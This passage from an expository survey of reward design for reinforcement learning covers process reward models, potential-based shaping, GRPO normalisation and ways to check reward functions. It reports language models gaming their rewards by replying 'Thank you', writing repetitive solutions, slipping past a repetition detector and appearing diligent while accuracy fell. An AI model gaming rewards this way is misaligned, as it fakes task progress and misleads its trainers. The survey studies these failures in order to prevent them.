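If η is 0.9, a step that scored 0.98 now earns 0, and a filler step that scored 0.12 earns −0.78. Extra steps can no longer raise the return. But like any penalty on steps, this favors stopping early, so the method depends on the reward for a correct answer to keep the model working.

*Delta* uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drops the last step's score. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Gao and colleagues report that both repairs stabilised training on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

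### The sum and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main problem is adding up the step scores at all. They trained a process reward model that gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. The table shows the model's scores for one answer from their training. The first three steps are preliminary thinking and the other six are the attempted solution, which contains mistakes.

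| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Minimum-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
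| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The individual scores look reasonable, but ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates each step by the sum of the scores from that step onwards. That sum is positive for every thinking step and negative for every solving step, so training makes the model more likely to think and less likely to solve. Cheng and colleagues saw models go as far as producing thinking with no solution.

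They propose judging an answer by its worst step instead. People often do this already when they use process reward models to pick the best of several finished answers, since one wrong step can ruin a proof however good the others are. Under this rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score, and the steps after it get 0. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70. Ten more good steps would add several points to a sum but would not change the minimum.

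In practice, the researchers keep the usual program and change the scores it adds up:

new score = score × e^(−score/T) / (sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps)

The fraction gives low scores more weight, and the smaller T is, the closer the total comes to the minimum. The last column of the table uses T = 1, and each value in it is the sum of the new scores from that step onwards. All nine values are negative, so training makes the whole answer less likely, and the likelihood of step 5, the first mistake, is reduced the most. The actual training used T = 0.1, which would give the worst step in this answer about 82% of the weight.

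### One step, or none

Two other exploits remained after the change. One came from the *baseline*, the amount that training subtracts from rewards to compare an answer with the rest of its group. An early version subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.6. An answer with three steps ends up with 0.3, and one with eight steps ends up with −0.2. In effect, the baseline penalized each step. The model learned to write everything as one very long step, which left the process reward model no separate steps to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that divides by the maximum permitted length, which is the same for every answer.

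In the other exploit, models skipped the problem and replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error to penalize. Taking the minimum of the step scores doesn't prevent this, because a real solution has many steps that could each score low, while a reply like "Thank you" has only one.

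The researchers responded by checking the final answer on some of the training problems, only a tenth of them in the combined version. The table gives average scores on five maths tests for three models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Training reward | 7B | 7B, maths version | 1.5B, maths version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
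| Process rewards only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Both, minimum | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training of the maths models collapsed at step 25 when it used the sum of the step rewards instead of the minimum. By step 80 the average had dropped to about 30, well below where the 7B model started. The minimum-based version reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30% of the steps.

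The headline score of 53.3 is 5 points above the score from training on correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one test, AMC23, where the model scored 82.5 instead of 60. The other two models' gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points are probably a better guide to what the method adds.

The scores also come from the best version of each model saved during training, which makes the runs that later went wrong look better than they were. With process rewards alone, the maths model began to exploit them by step 270. Its process rewards rose while its answers got worse, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only process rewards. Using the minimum therefore delayed the exploitation, but preventing it also required checking some final answers.

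A model can also exploit the reward for correct answers. In one run, the researchers used both rewards and doubled the process rewards. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These earned full marks, and training collapsed within five steps. When the researchers gave a reward of 0 to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

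### Partial progress that counts

When an agent works with files, a program can check them to measure how much of the job is done. Hu and colleagues built 1,170 such tasks, called TEV-Gym. In one, the agent has to rebuild a shop's database from six months of messy records. The program that creates the task first generates the correct database and then damages the files, so every correct intermediate state is known.

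After each turn, the method gives the agent's files a potential Φ between 0 and 1 by adding up credit for milestones. A milestone never gets more credit than the lowest-scoring milestone it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong table gets no credit. If the agent spoils finished work, the potential falls.

The agent earns the change in potential on each turn, multiplied by 0.25. These changes add up to the final potential, so the total for an attempt is

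reward = (1 if the work passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

Strict potential-based shaping would reset the final potential to 0, giving all failed attempts the same total reward, as the last section explained. Hu and colleagues therefore do not reset the final potential.

That changes what the agent is trained to maximise, but only within limits. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so a pass always earns more than a failure. But a policy that passes less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures reach a potential of 0.9, which earns them 0.225 each. Its average is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.33. Another policy passes 25% of the time and its failures have a potential of zero, so its average is about 0.31. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the first policy. Hu and colleagues show that such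 a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

A test of how much the progress reward adds used 192 attempts at versions of the database task, half by an untrained model of 27 billion parameters and half by the trained one. No attempt passed, so a reward only for passing would have taught the model nothing, but the potentials differed between attempts in all 24 groups. In one group, an attempt had built the complete database and then run out of room before submitting it.

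Training raised the 27B model's success rate from 12% to 16% on the computing and maths tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries rose from 17% to 28%, which is also the share for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 4% to 10%.

These gains combine the effects of new training tasks and the progress reward. The test that separates the two used a 9B model and found only small differences. On the same part of Agents' Last Exam, the model averaged 0.29 in partial credit when trained with the progress reward, compared with 0.25 when rewarded only for passing. It solved 11% of the tasks at least once, compared with 6%. The published fractions are consistent with a set of 18 tasks, which would mean it solved two tasks instead of one.

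Another version rewarded the potential itself on every turn, instead of the change in potential. It also averaged 0.29, but more of its attempts ran out of room before submitting, as one would expect when the model earns a bonus at each step for being nearly finished.

In a group where every attempt fails, the factor of 0.25 cancels out and the potential alone determines what the model learns. Hu and colleagues say this is safe only because their potential measures exact progress towards the correct result. They enforced this with checks on every task, which required that fourteen attempts to game the potential score 0 and that the potential reach 1 exactly when the work would pass. They cite a study published a few months earlier as a warning of what happens without such a link to the task.

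### A small reward at full strength

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. On every step the agent also predicted a few facts about what it would observe next, such as its location, and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in the accuracy of these predictions. Over an episode, these step rewards could total at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

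The agent with 4 billion parameters did well at first, but it began to get worse around step 45 of training, and by step 85 it no longer completed any task. Its predictions had become perfect because it had learned to spend all 50 steps of each attempt where nothing unexpected happened. (The title refers to an old puzzle in the theory of mind about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.) The same thing happened with smaller and larger models, and in every run in ALFWorld and a simulated web shop that kept this reward and the usual GRPO formula.

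By the inequality in the first section, extra rewards of at most 0.1 can't make up for losing 10, so completing the task was still the best policy. But the extra rewards misled the learner because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The four SpeechGym attempts show how. If every tool call were worth 0.01 instead of 0.1, they would earn 0.030, −0.010, 0.020 and 0.010. The average and the standard deviation would shrink tenfold too, so the relative scores would still be 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17. In general, for a step reward with weight λ in a group where nothing else differs,

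(λs − λ × average of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − average of s) / (standard deviation of s)

and λ has disappeared. When one attempt succeeds, its large reward dominates the standard deviation and the step rewards hardly matter. When all of them fail, the step rewards get the full force of training, however small they are. Wang tested weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The relative scores were about as large in each case, and no agent finished with a success rate above 1%.

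The collapse also reinforces itself. As the agent sticks to predictable places, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the prediction reward has more influence on what the agent learns.

In Wang's program, the formula compares individual steps, in groups of up to 200, rather than whole attempts. The rewards nearly cancel over an episode, but this didn't help because they still varied from step to step. The reward's potential also depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state of the house, so the reward isn't truly potential-based.

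Wang then stopped dividing by the standard deviation but still subtracted the group average. With the prediction reward, the agent's success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for an agent with the usual formula and no prediction reward. An agent with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, which suggests that the prediction reward did not help even when it did no harm.

Other changes helped less. Ignoring groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse but gave only 39.6%. Replacing the prediction reward with random numbers that varied just as much gave 23.4%. The random numbers disrupted learning, but the agent couldn't learn to control them and never settled into complete failure. Removing the prediction reward early in training prevented the collapse, but the agent did not recover if the reward was removed afterward.

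Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each, so small differences mean little. The collapse is much better supported, since it appeared in eleven runs. Giving a doubtful step reward a small weight therefore does not protect against it under this form of GRPO. Developers need either a step reward that is right even when every attempt fails or a different formula.

### Step points only for right answers

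A third option is to give step rewards only when the answer is right. Verma (2026) recommends this after training a 4B-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, an experience described in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*.

The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. Training on F1 alone didn't teach the model to search well, so Verma added a reward for answers whose words appeared in the documents the model found. The reward also included penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and badly formed requests, which brought the number of added terms to four. Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives a model something new to exploit.

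Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. By step 1,000, the model scored about 88% on using words from the documents and made about one search per question. Verma describes the model as having learned to look diligent. The figures are also consistent with a simpler strategy of searching once and copying words from the results. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum answer length in case the limit was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

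Verma's repair multiplies the added terms by a gate that depends on the answer:

reward = F1 + gate × (added rewards − penalties)

gate = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid is a standard function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the added terms total 0.5, a completely wrong answer receives a reward of 0.5 under the plain sum and 0 with the gate. A perfect answer receives about 1.37 with the gate. Verma chose a gradual gate over a yes-or-no one so that a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good searching.

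The evidence for the gate itself is thinner than the evidence for the problem. In Verma's comparisons, the version without a gate kept training but did worse, and the version with F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps and made far too many searches. Tests of the separate terms are unfinished: one ran out of memory, one was paused and one hadn't begun. Two evaluations of the final model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave it averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma treats its first place among the versions as established and its actual score as unresolved. So the advice to add a gate instead of adjusting the weights is a practitioner's judgement, backed by a few runs on one kind of task. (Verma also got about 15 points on questions that need several searches just by letting the model take four turns.)

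A gate removes much of the benefit of step rewards, because if every answer in a group is completely wrong, every reward is 0 again and the model learns nothing. None of the 192 attempts at the TEV database task would have earned a point under a gate that required finished work. Verma acknowledges this and advises developers whose models almost never succeed to start with worked examples, easier tasks or partial credit.

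The gate in this form also switches off the penalties. A model that is going to get the answer wrong receives no penalty for useless searches, however many it makes. A developer could keep the penalties outside the gate, but then a model that rarely succeeds might learn to stop searching.

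## Checking a reward function before training

The standard textbooks agree on how to choose a reward. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the one on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they want it done. Russell and Norvig give almost the same advice in their textbook on artificial intelligence. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good behaviour should put it into the agent's starting policy or its first value estimates. (Potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing those first estimates, as Wiewiora showed.)

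A reward for the outcome alone is often sparse, so an agent may never learn from it. Booth, Knox and colleagues make this point in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They also note that Sutton and Barto, who advise rewarding only the outcome, give an agent a bonus for exploring later in the same book. A designer who adds rewards needs to know whether the agent would still earn the most by doing the task, and can often work this out with arithmetic before any training.

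### Ranking a few runs by hand

People find it hard to say how many points a good drive deserves, but easy to say that one drive is better than another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) base a test on such comparisons in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer describes a few possible runs, ranks them from best to worst, and adds up the rewards each would earn. If ranking the runs by total reward gives a different order, the reward function has a flaw, whichever algorithm is used for training.

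"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Both returns could be calculated for nine published reward functions from driving research, and in seven of them the crash earned more.

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is one of the seven. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks it. On a one-kilometre route, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. The collision penalty equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

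Designers can compare policies in the same way. Suppose a car earns reward for the fraction of its route that it completes. One car always stops halfway, and another reaches the destination on half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Both earn an average reward of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

The test covers only the runs a designer thinks of, so the list should include some the designer doesn't want, such as waiting out the time limit, ending the episode at once or stopping at an intermediate step. The loop test checks for circling more systematically, and tests that alter a hint need a trained agent. If a trained agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest taking one of its runs, editing out the odd behaviour and comparing the returns of the original and edited runs. If the original has the higher return, the reward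 function probably encourages the behaviour.

### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward function can rank a parked car above a crash and still encourage reckless driving. Knox gives an example in which a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so driving beats staying parked. The two are equal at the success probability p where

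10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or about 83%. An agent that maximises this return will set off whenever its chance of arriving is higher than that, even if it would crash on nearly one drive in six.

In general, the break-even probability is

p = (idle − crash)/(success − crash)

where each word stands for the return from that run. To compare the result with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance:

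km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction is the number of successful drives for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half route driven before crashing.

They applied this to the two reward functions that had passed the ranking test. One trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1, crossing in four seconds returns 0.8 and crashing halfway returns −10.1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the chance of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so at that probability the car would collide about once every 0.11 km. The step penalty contributes to this by lowering the return for waiting. Without it, the figure would be about 0.21 km.

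Under the other function, a collision every 1.02 km is acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough, since the human figures include only collisions reported to the police and the simulated routes are very short, but neither problem is likely to account for a factor of 2,000.

A designer can correct the risk by increasing the penalty for crashes, but the penalty may have to be huge. On a one-kilometre route, the CARLA reward for a crash would have to be about −2 million to rule out a car that crashes once every 2,000 km. Knox warns that some training programs clip large rewards. If a program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of a million becomes a penalty of 1. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the agent would then drive whenever it was more likely to arrive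 than to crash.

A large penalty can also stop an agent from learning to drive. An agent that drives badly may learn that staying parked earns more reward than driving, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Turning the ranking into a score

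Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking test into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. When there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked differently)/(all pairs)

A score of 1 means the returns match the person's ranking exactly, and −1 means they reverse it. Suppose a person ranks a successful drive first, then staying parked, then the car that crashes one time in ten, then a certain crash. Knox's example rewards put the risky car above the parked one but match the person's order on the other five pairs, so they score (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

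The score can be computed even when nobody has written down the true reward. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged under suitable conditions, including that the runs share the same distribution of starting states.

In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward function that trained a good agent. But they only had to choose between finished reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All 11 watched 15 pairs of clips, knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and could see each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the score.

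Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are so small that one complete success and four complete failures would be enough to give the 20%. People who saw the score also reported a lower workload, but they did almost as much tuning, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

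### Plotting both returns

Some problems appear only in training, so Knox recommends recording two returns for every episode, one from the true reward and one that includes the shaping, and plotting both. If both rise, the shaping is probably helping. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the agent is collecting the extra rewards without getting better at the task. This happened with the frozen reward functions in the Atari study, where the learned reward rose as the game score fell. A designer who plotted only the shaped return would see steady improvement in both cases.

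Shaping can still do harm when both curves rise. Knox and colleagues point out that it can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. In one of the papers they reviewed, a racing car earned more for staying near the centre of the track. Its designers reported that it always tried to stay there, even though this kept it from driving the best line. The true return could have risen throughout training and still levelled off too low. To detect this, the designer needs a benchmark, such as a good human run or an agent trained without the shaping.

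### How designers work in practice

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers. The extra rewards encouraged cars to steer straight, overtake or stay in their lane. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Only two of the eight shaped reward functions they studied in detail came from papers that acknowledged the shaping.

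Most designers seem to choose rewards by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. All eight teams of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, and so did 92% of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts that Booth and colleagues surveyed.

A reward designed by testing it with one algorithm may suit only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this on Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

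Researchers trained agents with four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions that experts had written. One function led to a total true reward of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so luck had exaggerated the gap, but it was still large. A reward function's rank under one algorithm generally did not predict its rank under another well. For two of the four algorithms, the best function was the true reward itself, without shaping.

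In a second study, 30 experts had an hour to design a reward and train an agent on the same kind of grid. Of these experts, 97% shaped the reward, even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the true reward without shaping. That somewhat weakens the textbook critics' reply. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 made the intended behaviour optimal when the food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

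One of the functions that failed in the harder layout gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was either hungry or thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns roughly 0.45 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step, so the agent eats. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty on the way, the average falls to about 0.36, and staying at the water earns more.

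Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. A reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty works as a step bonus, even though that situation seems fairly good.

In the same study, 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards, meaning that an earlier reward function they had tried did clearly better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly easy to fail, since most of them had tried several functions and a clearly better result under any one of the algorithms counted as overfitting.

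Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Designers can then reasonably tune the second reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues would let designers revise the first only when an agent's behaviour shows them something about what they want.

### Milestones, fading and constraints

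A designer who finds a flaw can keep the extra reward but give it only once per episode, so the agent gains nothing by staying after it has collected the reward. The designer can also add up all the milestone bonuses in advance and check that the total is less than the reward for reaching the goal.

A reward function printed by Wang and colleagues shows the difference between one-time and per-step bonuses. A language model wrote it for DoorKey, the key-and-door task. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. At γ = 0.99, holding the key forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as reaching the goal. In a short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Three revisions removed the per-step bonus but kept the one-time bonuses, and a fully trained agent then succeeded 99% of the time. The revisions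 also changed other things, and the final agent trained for longer, so removing the per-step bonus may not explain the whole gain.

Even a bonus given only once can change the best route. An agent will detour to fetch a key it doesn't need if the bonus for the key is larger than the reward the agent loses by reaching the goal later.

Another option is to fade out the extra reward during training. Once it reaches zero, the agent trains on the true reward alone, so the best policy in training is also the best under the true reward. Knox lists this among the safe methods, and the results for PIES, which fades out advice, support it on small tasks. But the agent's behavior may be slow to change. On the board from the first section, a bonus of 0.5 for each move that ended at the start made staying there worth 5. Once the bonus is gone, the table entry for staying falls by only about 1% per visit.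 If the agent has also stopped exploring by then, it may never find the goal. The language-model agents that learned to seek predictable places didn't recover when Wang removed their prediction reward late in training.

Raising a collision penalty gradually is the same idea in reverse. Knox and colleagues propose it without testing it.

A constraint limits or penalises a known way of cheating instead of rewarding a way of succeeding. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested one on a simulated robot in a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. Its training reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that look clean, so covering dirt earns the same reward as picking it up. The true reward counts loads that reach the bin.

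After training on the sensor reward, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor measure, but it had covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and another of 2 for ending the episode still holding dirt. The robot again scored 23, but this time it covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads.

The penalty discourages covering dirt because each use of the rug now earns 1 − 2 = −1. It works less well on abandoned loads because the robot gets its point when it picks the dirt up but isn't penalised until step 40. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 30 steps away counts for 0.43, less than the point already earned. Osei's tally for the final run includes one penalised event, which must have been a load the robot was still carrying.

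The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the robot's true score fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. Both robots also worked on a single fixed layout.

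Osei proves that in this grid, the points gained from the sensor always equal the loads delivered plus the number of penalised events. A program that allowed at most K such events would therefore keep the true score within K of the sensor gain. Osei didn't train an agent under such a limit, and the proof depends on knowing every possible exploit. Rewarding each milestone only once is probably the better first choice for most designers, because listing useful steps is easier than listing every exploit.

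### When a language model writes the reward

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions. Wang and colleagues inspected such functions for small grid tasks and found two common faults. One was *reward flooding*, in which a bonus on every step outweighs the reward for the task, as it did for the agent that walked in circles. The other was an error about how the program worked, such as treating the code for "turn left" as a direction of travel. Less often, the bonuses were too small to help.

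Their method tests the first version of the reward function by training an agent on it for 500 episodes. A program then checks the results for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns of possible exploitation. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the results and the warnings, and rewrites the function, up to three times. The table gives average success rates after full training on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, another key-and-door task.

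| Reward function | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using the results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using the results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using the results, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

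Most of the improvement over revising from the results alone came from the list of common faults, which is the same for every task. The warnings may also have helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

When Wang and colleagues gave the language model that list and a full description of the program before its first attempt, the misunderstandings disappeared and revision helped less. They tested three language models on both tasks, and the gain from revision was not statistically significant in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor at the first attempt, and 99.9% on both after revision.

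The warnings can also do harm. Simulated running and hopping tasks have no moment of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of exploitation in every round. The language model responded by removing rewards that had been helping. On KeyCorridor, runs without the exploitation warning did better than runs with it, 100% against 71%, though each figure comes from only three runs.

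On two of the other grid tasks, agents did best with no shaping at all. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, they succeeded 64% of the time with the true reward alone, 38% with the model's first attempt at shaping and 54% after revision. In FourRooms, where the agent must find a goal among several rooms, even the hand-written shaping lowered the success rate, from 27% to 18%. A designer who tests only shaped rewards would miss this, so at least one agent should train on the true reward alone.
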